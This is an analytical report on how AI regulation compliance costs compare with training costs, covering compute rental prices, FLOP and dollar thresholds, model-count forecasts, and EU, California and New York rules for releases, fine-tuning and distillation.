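Until late 2025, according to SemiAnalysis, most of the industry expected H100 prices to fall as Blackwell chips arrived. But coding agents, image and video generation, and the spread of open-weight models made demand grow faster than supply. Contract prices for two common types of memory headed toward four and five times their level of a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the parts, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new data centers. By March 2026, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

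AI developers also renewed their old H100 contracts, which kept those chips off the market. SemiAnalysis predicted that rents would keep rising, and so far they have. It reasoned that customers who earn several times what they spend on AI tools will pay more for them.

Sarı lists Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, at $7.99 an hour on demand, about twice the price of an H100, so renting a B200 instead saves money only if it does more than about twice as much work per hour. The median rent for chips from before 2020 fell from $1.77 to $1.06 between October 2024 and November 2026, although the mix of chips and sellers changed over that period.

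The choice of supplier can affect the price of compute as much as several years of progress. In early November, on-demand listings for the H200, a later version of the H100, ranged from $2.09 an hour at Beam to $13.78 at Microsoft Azure. This 6.6-fold difference is equivalent to nearly five years of improvement at 49 percent a year, though some of it reflects different machines and services.

A developer can also cut its training cost even if compute rental prices stay the same. At $2.74 an hour, moving from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic would cut the cost of the training run from $192 million to about $96 million. The switch would change the cost share as much as 1.7 years of hardware progress.

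For a company crossing the threshold this winter, the relevant price is the current rental price of compute, which makes compliance a smaller share of training cost than it was a year ago. A legislature setting a FLOP threshold for the next decade should give more weight to the long-run price trend, because a shortage can end when new capacity opens, but the threshold will stay the same unless the law is amended.

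### How many models cross the thresholds

More models pass a fixed threshold every year, partly because compute gets cheaper but mostly because developers spend more. By Epoch AI's growth rates, better price-performance accounts for about a quarter of the growth in frontier training compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. Bigger budgets, which pay for more chips and longer runs, account for the rest. Many models that cross the threshold will therefore come from companies whose cost share is falling.

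Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the number of models by starting with the world's supply of AI computing and dividing it up:

1. Total computing for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of one forecast of supply (3.4-fold) and the historical growth of training compute (6.3-fold), with three times as much weight on the forecast.
2. Developers use 40 percent of the total to train models they release in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028.
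3. The largest run of each year takes between 5 and 50 percent of that training compute.
4. Models within a factor of ten of the largest run take about 90 percent, models in the next tenfold band take about 9 percent, and so on down. This follows the pattern of 2017 to 2023.
5. A program draws models at random in each size band until it has used up the band's compute, and it repeats the whole exercise 1,000 times.

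The table gives the median forecast for the total number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90 percent range in parentheses.

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |

About half of the models above the EU's threshold in 2028 would be below 10^26 FLOP, where the cost share is most likely to be high. The totals include old models that developers may have withdrawn and models available only outside the EU, so they overstate how many the AI Act would cover at any one time. But they also leave out versions modified by other companies, and they rely on a database of notable models that omits some smaller ones.

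Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the 90 percent range. They call this considerable evidence that the forecasts will hold, but they had fitted the model to data from 2017 to 2023, so the test mainly shows that the model can reproduce data used to fit it.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) instead projects the size of the largest training run from investment, price-performance and training time, then assumes other models are distributed below it as they have been in the past. The median projection has about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and more than 200 by 2030. The 2027 figure is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but the 2028 figure is well above their 47. Both forecasts use the same database, so their agreement for 2027 is only weak confirmation.

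Epoch AI also modeled more extreme scenarios, ranging from about 10 to 80 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027. In the low scenario, investment stalls after companies finish the clusters they are already building, and only one or two developers keep spending at the frontier. Few new companies would then cross the threshold, and their cost share would depend mainly on falling chip prices.

The latest itemized count is Epoch AI's list of 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. The newest entries, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Veo 3, date from the middle of 2025, so the list probably misses a great many models by now. It also counts fine-tuned versions as part of the original model and includes Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training.

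Even for the period it covers, the count is uncertain. Many developers don't disclose their training compute, so Epoch AI often inferred it from test scores. When Epoch AI checked this method against models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Six of the 33 models have estimates of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP or less, so a small error could put them below the threshold. Another 22 models are probably below it, but Epoch AI could not rule them out.

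Only 12 developers made the 33 models, and 19 of the models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The number of models is therefore a poor guide to how many companies have to pay for compliance. Only two of the models, xAI's Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI labels the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative.

### Why a dollar test holds the share steady

California's vetoed SB 1047 also set a $100 million minimum for computing costs, so a fixed compliance cost of $1.5 million could never have exceeded 1.5 percent of the cost of the cheapest covered run, however far prices fell. With only a FLOP threshold, the share would reach 7.4 percent after four years of the 49 percent trend.

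The dollar test achieves this by raising the effective FLOP threshold as prices fall. If 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million today, $100 million will buy 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP in two years and 4.9 × 10^26 in four. A developer whose model falls between the old and new thresholds is exempt and pays no compliance costs. This limits the cost share, but by its fifth year the law no longer covers some models that it would have covered in its first.

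When rents rise enough, coverage depends only on the FLOP test. A 16-bit run at 10^26 FLOP costs more than $100 million whenever an H100 rents for more than about $1.42 an hour, and every price in the table above is higher than that. At the October 2026 rent of $2.74, the cheapest 16-bit run covered by SB 1047 would have cost $192 million, so the $100 million test would not have changed which 16-bit runs were covered.

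For an 8-bit run, the dollar test would now determine coverage. At $2.74 an hour the run costs about $96 million and would be exempt, but at Sarı's reserved rate of $3.26 it costs about $114 million and would be covered, even though the model and the number of operations are the same. A FLOP count doesn't change with the supplier or the month, so it is easier for a regulator to check and for a developer to plan around.

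A dollar test also doesn't limit the cost of compliance. If new duties doubled the fixed compliance cost to $3 million, the maximum share would double to 3 percent. Nor does the test help a developer that spends $100 million training a model and abandons it before earning anything from it, since the developer may already have paid for much of the compliance work.

### How better algorithms add to the pressure

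Better training methods let developers reach the same abilities with fewer operations, so a regulator who wants to keep covering models with those abilities has to lower the threshold. The lower threshold covers cheaper training runs and raises the cost share for their developers.

The size of the effect depends on how fast algorithms improve. Epoch AI's 2025 projection cites estimates from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. The table starts with a $100 million run at 10^26 FLOP and assumes that price-performance rises 49 percent a year and that the regulator lowers the threshold enough to cover the same abilities two years later.

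| Yearly gain from algorithms | Threshold after two years | Cost of a run at the threshold | $1.5 million as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 FLOP | $45 million | 3.3% |
| 1.8-fold | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP | $14 million | 11% |
| 5.3-fold | 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP | $1.6 million | 94% |

In 2024, CNAS projected that the cost of training a model of a given ability would fall about 1,000-fold in five years. That is roughly fourfold a year, which falls between the last two rows. At that rate, matching a $100 million model would cost about $6 million after two years, and the compliance share would be 24 percent.

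If legislators lowered the threshold as models of a given ability came to need less training compute, it would therefore soon cover developers for whom compliance is a large expense. There may still be good reasons to cover them, since a low training cost does not make a dangerous model safer. But legislators could no longer argue that the duties apply only to companies that will hardly notice the cost.

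Some estimates of the fall in AI costs are larger, but they are easy to misapply to the compliance cost share. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen about 5- to 10-fold a year across tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering.

The cost of running a finished model can fall without training becoming cheaper, either because someone writes better software for serving the model or because competition lowers prices. Some decisions move the two costs in opposite directions. For example, a developer can train a small model for much longer than usual so that it performs like a larger one, which raises the training cost but lowers the cost of each answer.

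Falling running costs lower the cost of compliance, because a developer has to run a model to test it. A company that matches last year's best models should be able to run last year's tests for much less than the original developer paid. The leading developers save less, because their newest models are expensive to run and may need longer tests.

Training efficiency is particularly hard to measure for reinforcement learning, which takes up a growing part of development. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* suggests that reinforcement learning has probably become substantially more efficient since OpenAI's early reasoning models, but says that data on how it scales is limited.

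### Will the EU move its threshold?

The European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without a new law. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, it "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Delegated acts let the Commission adjust details of a law under a power written into that law. The Article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as example reasons to act, but it doesn't specify whether the threshold should rise or fall, or mention the cost to developers.

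France and Germany want a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The only European developer on Epoch AI's list is France's Mistral, whose two models were trained with an estimated 1.1 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A threshold of 10^26 would have exempted both, along with most of the American and Chinese models that have estimates.

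Bertuzzi also reports that experts including Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, support revising the threshold and letting developers rebut the presumption that their model poses a systemic risk. A successful rebuttal could spare a developer years of duties, but it would first require evidence, and evaluation is already the largest cost in The Future Society's estimate at 10^25 FLOP. The savings would be greatest on security, risk management and reporting, which the memo mostly leaves out.

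In the most specific proposal, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They argue that the current one covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. If we use The Future Society's figure for compliance costs and Clark's rental estimates, the change would cut the share for the cheapest covered run from about 11 percent of the rent to 1.5 percent. The study gives the opinion of outside experts, not the Commission's position.

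Their main concern is the regulator's capacity. They say algorithmic progress is a reason to lower the threshold, but limited staff and society's growing ability to cope with a given level of AI are reasons to raise it. They would resolve the conflict by using the threshold only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, rather than to track a fixed level of ability. Even forecasting how many models the current threshold will cover is difficult. Their own projections for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 range from 25 models to 2,007.

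Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year and also discuss tying it to the frontier, for example at one-tenth of the largest known training run. Kumar and Manning's forecast supports tying it to the frontier as a way to keep the workload stable. In their median projection, 14 to 16 new models fall within a factor of ten of the largest run each year from 2025 to 2028. A threshold that rose with the frontier would also become more expensive to reach each year, so the cost share for the cheapest covered run would fall much as it does for frontier developers.

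A moving threshold makes planning harder for companies near it. A developer would have to guess how large its competitors' training runs will be, and many competitors don't publish those numbers. Some companies would pay for compliance work they turned out not to need. A moving threshold also stops covering models that are no longer near the frontier, even though they are just as capable as when the law covered them.

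The AI Act offers a partial remedy by letting the Commission classify a model as posing systemic risk even if it is below the threshold. A high threshold combined with this power would exempt most cheap models while covering the dangerous ones. But compliance could cost as much as training for the few small developers whose models the Commission classified this way.

For more than a year, the Commission has considered changing the threshold. It planned to brief member states in September 2025, and an internal note from February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among that year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that by April the Commission still had not committed to an update, although experts and governments had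 urged one and tens of models were about to pass the threshold. The rules became enforceable in August with the threshold unchanged, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act to change it by early December 2026.

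## Do frequent model releases multiply the cost?

Frequent releases multiply the cost of testing and reporting on models, but not the cost of company-wide duties such as maintaining a safety framework. If a developer spends $0.5 million a year on company-wide duties and $0.6 million on each release, eight releases bring the total to $5.3 million. That is 5.3 percent of a $100 million yearly development budget, but 0.05 percent of a $10 billion one. Later releases probably add less than this example assumes, because European and state rules let a developer reuse some of its earlier work.

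### Which duties recur with each release?

Some duties apply once to the company, some apply to each model or release, and the rest apply when an incident or other event occurs. The table sorts the main duties into these three groups. The EU column draws on the Safety and Security chapter of the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) and on the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The state columns follow California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended. In both states, the company duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

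| Duty owed | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per company | Safety framework, assessed at least every 12 months; named people responsible for risk; copyright policy | Published framework, reviewed every year; summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | The same, plus a disclosure statement every two years and a share of the oversight office's costs |
| Per model or release | Notification, technical documentation, full risk assessment and Model Report | Transparency report | Transparency report |
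| After an event | First incident report within 2 to 15 days; updated Model Report after a material change | Incident report within 15 days | Incident report within 72 hours |

Both states require a transparency report when a developer deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version" of an existing one. This requirement applies regardless of what the modification cost, so even a $5 million update can require a report.

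Neither law defines "substantially modified". A large developer has to explain in its framework how it decides when a change is big enough to report, which gives it some control over how many reports it must file. It can't change that method without disclosing it, since it must publish any "material modification" of the framework, with a justification, within 30 days. DLA Piper (2025) points out that California's law doesn't define "material modification" either. Smaller developers also have to report on substantially modified models but don't need a framework, so they must judge each case without a published rule of their own.

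Versions that never leave the company don't require a transparency report. New York's definition of deployment also excludes sharing a model with outsiders mainly for development or evaluation. Large developers instead cover internal use in periodic summaries, which don't increase in number with each release.

Incident costs depend more on how many people use a developer's models, and for what, than on how often it releases new ones. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that California's reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the deadline for the first report is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The developer then files an update at least every four weeks until it resolves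 the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. An incident that took six months to resolve would need about eight filings. A developer can combine similar incidents in one report, which reduces the number of filings if several of its models share a fault.

### The yearly bill

Leaving out incidents, which are hard to predict, the yearly cost is:

yearly cost = company cost + releases × cost per release

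The $0.5 million and $0.6 million figures are illustrative, but they are close to The Future Society's estimates for a model at 10^25 FLOP, which are about $0.67 million for internal and outside evaluations and about $0.39 million for documentation and a quality management system.

| Releases a year | Yearly cost | Share of $100 million | Share of $1 billion | Share of $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
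| 1 | $1.1 million | 1.1% | 0.11% | 0.01% |
| 4 | $2.9 million | 2.9% | 0.29% | 0.03% |
| 8 | $5.3 million | 5.3% | 0.53% | 0.05% |
| 30 | $18.5 million | 18.5% | 1.9% | 0.19% |

Dividing the formula by the yearly budget gives a more useful version:

yearly share = company cost / budget + cost per release / average budget per release

With $100 million for eight releases, the developer can spend an average of $12.5 million on each. The $0.6 million compliance cost per release is 4.8 percent of that, and the company cost adds another 0.5 percent. To keep the total share at 2 percent, this developer could make only two releases a year, while a developer with $10 billion could make more than 300.

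A developer with $100 million a year could not afford eight new frontier models. If it spent 10 to 23 percent of its budget on final training runs, as the companies Denain and Wu studied did, it would have $10 million to $23 million, roughly the price of one run at 10^25 FLOP. Most of its eight releases would have to be updates to an existing model, so its compliance bill depends heavily on whether an update needs a full new assessment.

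Compliance can also be a small share of a company's yearly spending but a large share of the cost of one release. Suppose a company spends $5 million improving a model and $0.6 million assessing and reporting on the new version. Compliance adds 12 percent to the cost of the update, whether the company's yearly budget is $100 million or $10 billion. The larger company will hardly notice the expense in its accounts, but the manager deciding whether to release the update may still take it into account.

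Developers could release fewer, larger updates. Releasing four $5 million improvements together, with one $0.6 million report, would lower the share to 3 percent. But customers would wait longer for the improvements that were ready first, and for a popular model, the lost sales could easily exceed the $1.8 million saved on reports.

The cost per release should also fall with practice. At The Future Society's staffing levels, eight assessments a year at 10^25 FLOP would take 160 person-months, or about 13 full-time employees. A permanent team of that size could reuse its tests, software and report templates for each model, whereas a company that releases one model a year has to assemble or retrain much of its team each time.

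### How often do developers release models?

Belfield's argument for compute thresholds assumed that each leading company would attempt one or two frontier training runs a year. Releases are now much more frequent. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, as Artificial Analysis reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). At that rate, it would release about 30 models a year. Using the illustrative costs above, compliance for those models would cost $18.5 million, still under 0.2 percent of a $10 billion budget.

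Anthropic published its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* in September 2026 and released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9. This pace may not last. The company's chief executive, Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved.

For companies of this size, time is a tighter constraint than money. The Code of Practice gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most model evaluations. At Google's recent pace of four models in seven weeks, a company would need 80 business days of evaluation for every 35 business days that pass. It would therefore have more than two evaluations under way at once, on average, each needing staff and chips.

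A small developer can run into the same problem with fewer releases. If it has only one team that can test for biological or cyber risks, a second model has to wait until that team finishes testing the first.

### When does the EU treat an update as a new model?

In the EU, a developer's later versions of a model usually count as the same model. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of its large pre-training run, the main run that builds its general abilities. Any later development by or on behalf of the same company is part of the same model, even after release. Different rules apply when another company modifies the model.

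The developer therefore notifies the Commission once for a model and its later versions, and keeps one set of technical documentation up to date for these versions. It can write a single copyright policy for all its models. The guidelines also allow it to develop some governance measures once and apply them across its models. Under this approach, Google's four recent models would count as one model if they came from the same large pre-training run, and as four if each had its own.

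The guidelines aren't binding on developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so a developer that follows them runs little risk of a dispute with the Commission over how many models it has.

Grouping versions has a drawback for a developer just below the threshold. The compute for updates counts toward the original model's total, and developers should monitor that total throughout the model's life under the guidelines. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and later adds slightly more than 2 × 10^24. The added compute costs about $3.3 million at March 2026 rental prices and brings the total past 10^25 FLOP. By The Future Society's estimate, the company then faces about $1.06 million in compliance costs, nearly a third of what it paid for the added compute.

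A developer may also have to assess the same model several times. The Code of Practice requires a developer to update its Model Report when it has reason to believe that its case for the model's safety has been "materially undermined". Examples include further training that materially changes the model's abilities, access to new tools, and an increase in the compute the model uses to answer. If the developer plans such a change, it must finish the updated report and the risk assessment behind it before releasing the new version.

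A developer may also have to reassess a model it hasn't changed if researchers find a much better way to test for a dangerous ability, or if a similar model causes a serious incident. The number of releases is then a poor guide to the number of reports, particularly for a company that still sells many old models.

Developers must also update the report for their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip the update if the model's abilities, behavior and access to tools haven't changed, or if they will release a more capable model within a month. A company that replaces its best model every few weeks would rarely have to make this periodic update, so frequent releases reduce this part of the work.

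### How much of the last assessment can a developer reuse?

Under the Code, a developer doesn't have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. It can refer to reports the EU's AI Office already has, and it can write one Model Report for several models if it can't explain the risk work on one without referring to the others.

If reuse cut the compliance cost of an update from $0.6 million to $0.15 million, compliance for one new model and seven updates would cost $2.15 million a year, including the company cost. That is about 2.2 percent of a $100 million budget, compared with 5.3 percent if every release cost the full amount. For the $5 million update, compliance would fall from 12 percent of the update's cost to 3 percent. The $0.15 million is a guess, and it would be too low for an update that gave the model a new dangerous ability.

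The Code offers a larger reduction for a "similarly safe or safer" model. The developer compares the new model with a reference model, usually one that has already been through a full assessment, and must meet three conditions for each risk:

1. It doesn't foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
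3. It knows of no difference in design, behavior or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

If a model qualifies for a given risk, its developer doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk before release, and doesn't have to give independent researchers free access to test for it afterward. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates. The developer still has to identify the risks, run the benchmarks and justify the comparison in its report. Outside evaluation accounts for only about $149,000 of The Future Society's estimate at 10^25 FLOP, so most of the potential savings would have to come from less internal testing.

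The reduction suits a cheaper or smaller version of a company's best model. It is much less useful for a new flagship, which the company usually builds to outscore all its earlier models.

The option to compare a new model with a reference model also helps established developers more than newcomers. A company automatically knows enough about its own models to use them as references, but it can use another company's model only if it has all the information a full assessment would require, including the parameters. A downloadable model may not come with the rest of that information. A newcomer's first model will therefore usually need the full assessment, while established competitors can compare their new models with their earlier ones.

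Relying on a reference model carries some risk of later costs. If the reference turns out to be less safe than the developer thought, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete all the work it skipped. A company that had justified five models by comparing them with the same reference might have to assess all five at once.

Newcomers may benefit more from a separate exemption in the Code. The Code's security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. A company whose first model at 10^25 FLOP is less capable than the best open model could therefore avoid the cost of security, which may be the largest cost missing from The Future Society's estimate.

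In California and New York, the transparency report can be part of the system card that many developers already publish, and the same report would serve both states. If adapting the card took 100 hours for each release at $395 an hour, eight releases a year would cost about $316,000.

A large developer's report summarizes the risk assessments its own framework requires, so the report can be brief if the framework requires only a quick check of a minor update.

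Smaller developers have to produce only the short version of the report. At 40 hours per report and a lawyer's wage of $100.61 an hour, eight reports would cost about $32,000, or 0.03 percent of a $100 million budget. The $0.6 million figure is therefore far too high for a small developer covered only by the state laws.

### Could AI do the repeated work?

Tasks that recur with every release are well suited to automation, since much of the work is running similar tests and filling in similar reports. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) argue in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, that future AI systems will do many compliance tasks cheaply and with little supervision. They expect AI to run safety tests, search other models for weaknesses, monitor for incidents, file transparency reports and correspond with regulators. Some developers already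 use AI to attack their own models as part of safety testing.

If automation cut the cost per release from $0.6 million to $0.1 million, eight releases would cost $1.3 million a year, including the company cost, and compliance would be 2 percent of the cost of a $5 million update. Automation would also replace some spending on salaries with spending on computing, so more of the compliance cost would fall as training costs fall.

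O'Keefe and Frazier also describe tasks that AI can't take over or speed up much. An AI agent can't physically guard a data center, and some safety tests need people to interact with the model. If a law required developers to wait six months before releasing a model's parameters, automation would not shorten the wait. Nor would it shorten studies of how much a model helps human novices, which the Code of Practice lists as an example of an evaluation method.

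The prediction of lower costs assumes that the amount of regulation won't change. That may not hold in the EU, because the Code requires evaluations that are at least "state-of-the-art". If AI makes it cheap to run ten times as many tests, regulators may come to expect ten times as many, and the total cost could stay about the same.

A law may also take effect before the tools to automate compliance exist. O'Keefe and Frazier propose an "automatability trigger", a clause that delays a law until compliance is cheap enough. Their example bill would penalize exporting a model without authorization if the model was trained with more than $10 million of compute and made it much easier for a novice to engineer a pathogen. The law would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found an automated test that had error rates of at most 1 percent and cost at most $10,000 per model.

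At $10,000 per test, testing eight releases a year would cost $80,000, and one test would equal 0.2 percent of the cost of a $5 million update. Unlike a compute threshold, the trigger would limit the test's cost for every developer, including one that released a new version each week.

O'Keefe and Frazier also acknowledge a serious weakness in the trigger. Dangerous abilities could arrive before a cheap and accurate test for them, so the law would not yet be in force when people most needed it. Regulators would also find it hard to measure how much a tool would save the companies required to use it. A reliable automated test of whether a model can help engineer pathogens could itself be dangerous, because someone could use its scores to train a model to get better at it.

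## Who bears the cost when a model is fine-tuned or distilled?

Compliance can be a much larger share of training cost for a company that modifies another developer's model than for the original developer, because the modifier pays only for the change. In the EU, a company modifying a 10^25 FLOP model usually takes on the developer's duties once it has spent about $3.3 million on compute, and a $1 million compliance cost would be about 30 percent of that. For a 10^26 FLOP model, the figures are about $33 million and 3 percent. Few modifiers spend that much today. The California and New York laws probably exempt any modifier that hasn't itself used more than 10^26 FLOP.

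### The EU's one-third rule

The AI Act places its duties on a model's "provider", normally the company that developed it and offers it in the EU. The Act doesn't specify when a company that changes someone else's model becomes a provider too. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company becomes a provider when its change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the change used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

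The Commission set the threshold as a fraction because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. A fixed number of FLOP would cover minor changes to large models and miss drastic changes to small ones.

Given this fraction, a modifier that has only just crossed the line has three times the original developer's cost share if compliance costs both companies the same. The table assumes that compliance costs $1 million, close to The Future Society's estimate for one model.

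| Original model | One-third of its compute | Cost at Clark's estimate | $1 million as a share | Cost at March 2026 prices | $1 million as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | $3.3 million | 30% | $5.5 million | 18% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | $33 million | 3% | $55 million | 1.8% |

Including staff costs in the training cost lowers the compliance share, as it did for original developers. A modifier that spends $3.3 million on compute and $5 million on payroll would have a share of 12 percent.

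Whether $1 million is the right compliance cost to use depends on the original model. If that model is below the systemic-risk level, the modifier only has to document its own changes, and its copyright policy and training-data summary only have to cover the data it added. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents this limit as a way to support innovation. Complying could take a few days of work.

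If the original is a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified version is one too. The modifier then takes on all the systemic-risk duties, from notification to security. The Commission reasons that the original developer could not have foreseen how such a large change would affect the risks. A modifier would find it hard to test only the change, since combining old abilities with new ones may create a new danger. So $1 million is not obviously too high for a company that added only a quarter of the final model's compute.

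The modifier can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced and so poses no systemic risk. This argument could work well for someone improving an old open model, because the Commission expects the standard for "most advanced" to rise over time. But the modifier has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides.

### When the modifier doesn't know the original compute

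*California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Curl, 2025) points out that Alibaba did not disclose the training compute for Qwen, a widely used open model. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies such a model should try to estimate the original training compute, for instance from the model's size and the amount of training data. The Commission accepts estimates that the company believes are accurate to within 30 percent.

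If the modifier can't estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission uses a legal threshold in its place. The trigger is then a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise. The Commission generally considers a model to be general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP.

The fallback can be expensive for companies that modify very large models. Suppose a developer releases a 10^26 FLOP model and reveals too little for anyone to estimate its compute. A modifier then becomes a provider after spending about $3.3 million instead of $33 million, although it has added only about 3 percent to the original compute. The original developer's decision not to disclose more therefore raises the modifier's compliance cost at that point from 3 percent of its training cost to 30 percent.

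For smaller models, the fallback trigger is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or roughly $33,000 of compute. If documenting the change took 40 hours at a lawyer's wage of $100.61 an hour, it would cost about $4,000, or 12 percent of the compute cost.

The one-third rule also leaves a gap just below the systemic-risk threshold. A developer that trained a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP crosses the threshold if it adds another 2.1 × 10^24. But a different company that adds the same amount to that model has used only 26 percent of the original compute, so under the indicative test it does not become a provider.

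Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service without handing over the parameters. The guidelines leave such cases to individual assessment but list control of the parameters as an important factor. A customer who fine-tunes this way may therefore not count as the modifier, and the compute used may be added to the original developer's total.

### What SB 1047 would have done

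California's vetoed SB 1047 used a fixed amount of compute instead of a fraction. According to the bill text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a company that fine-tuned a covered model would have become a developer itself only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $10 million.

The $10 million test would rarely have mattered, because fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 FLOP costs about $30 million at Clark's estimate and $50 million at March 2026 prices. A $1 million compliance cost would therefore have been 2 to 3.3 percent of the modifier's compute bill. The share could have reached 10 percent, as the $10 million figure alone implies, only after compute became three to five times cheaper. That would take about three to four years at Epoch AI's rate of 49 percent a year.

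Under an earlier draft of SB 1047, quoted in Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a fine-tuned model stopped being a "derivative" of the original once the fine-tuning took more than 25 percent of the original compute. For a 10^26 FLOP model, that is $25 million at Clark's estimate, close to the final text's $30 million. The gap grows with model size. For a 10^27 FLOP model, the 25 percent test would have let a modifier spend $250 million before becoming responsible, while the final text kept the threshold at $30 million.

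### Could California or New York catch a small modifier?

The nearly identical definitions in SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act don't clearly settle who bears the cost. Both laws add the compute used for later fine-tuning to that of the original training run, so if someone releases a 10^26 FLOP model for download, a startup that spends $50,000 fine-tuning it seems to end up with a frontier model.

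The startup probably isn't a "frontier developer", though. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page reproduces the definition, which requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. This most naturally means that the company must have used the compute itself. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same wording.

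The law can also be read more broadly, because the definition refers back to the part that adds the original training run's compute to the total. Curl says the statute seems to count compute cumulatively and warns that Airbnb, which uses Qwen extensively, might technically become a frontier developer by fine-tuning it for customer service. Curl doesn't discuss the "person has used" wording, which is the best argument against that result. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the law covers them.

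On the broader reading, the compliance cost would depend heavily on revenue. The startup would owe a short transparency report, which might take 40 hours and cost $4,000, or 8 percent of the $50,000 it spent on fine-tuning. A company with more than $500 million in revenue would also need a safety framework. If the framework cost $500,000 a year, that would be ten times the cost of the fine-tuning, though a company of that size could easily pay it.

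California may clear this up. By January 1, 2027, the Department of Technology has to recommend whether to change the definitions, with the aim of applying "frontier developer" to companies "who are themselves at the frontier". It also has to consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it. Curl suggests counting cumulative compute but limiting the duties to companies with a substantial AI development business. The department can't make that change itself, because its recommendations go to the legislature.

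### Distilled models

Distillation is harder to regulate with a compute threshold, since the student model can be nearly as capable as its teacher after far less training. Of the four laws, only the first RAISE Act had a specific rule for distillation. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if its final training run cost more than $5 million.

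A $1 million compliance cost would be 20 percent of the cost of a $5 million distillation run. But a company that only distilled models would have needed about 20 such runs to meet the law's $100 million spending threshold and face any compliance cost. The distillation rule mainly stopped large developers from treating their own smaller models as exempt. It covered only student models smaller than their teachers and excluded models distilled from other distilled models.

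The 2026 amendment removed the distillation rule, and SB 53 doesn't have one either. Curl argues that California may need to count the teacher's compute, because otherwise a developer could train a large model, distill it and release only the student, which would fall outside the law.

In the EU, a developer that trains a student model on a teacher model's output has to count the compute used to generate that output, including any discarded output, unless the data is publicly available. It doesn't have to count the compute used to train the teacher. Suppose a 500-billion-parameter teacher generates one trillion tokens, and a company trains a 50-billion-parameter student on them. Generating the data takes about 10^24 FLOP and training the student takes 3 × 10^23. The total is 13 percent of the EU threshold, even if training the teacher took 10^26 FLOP.

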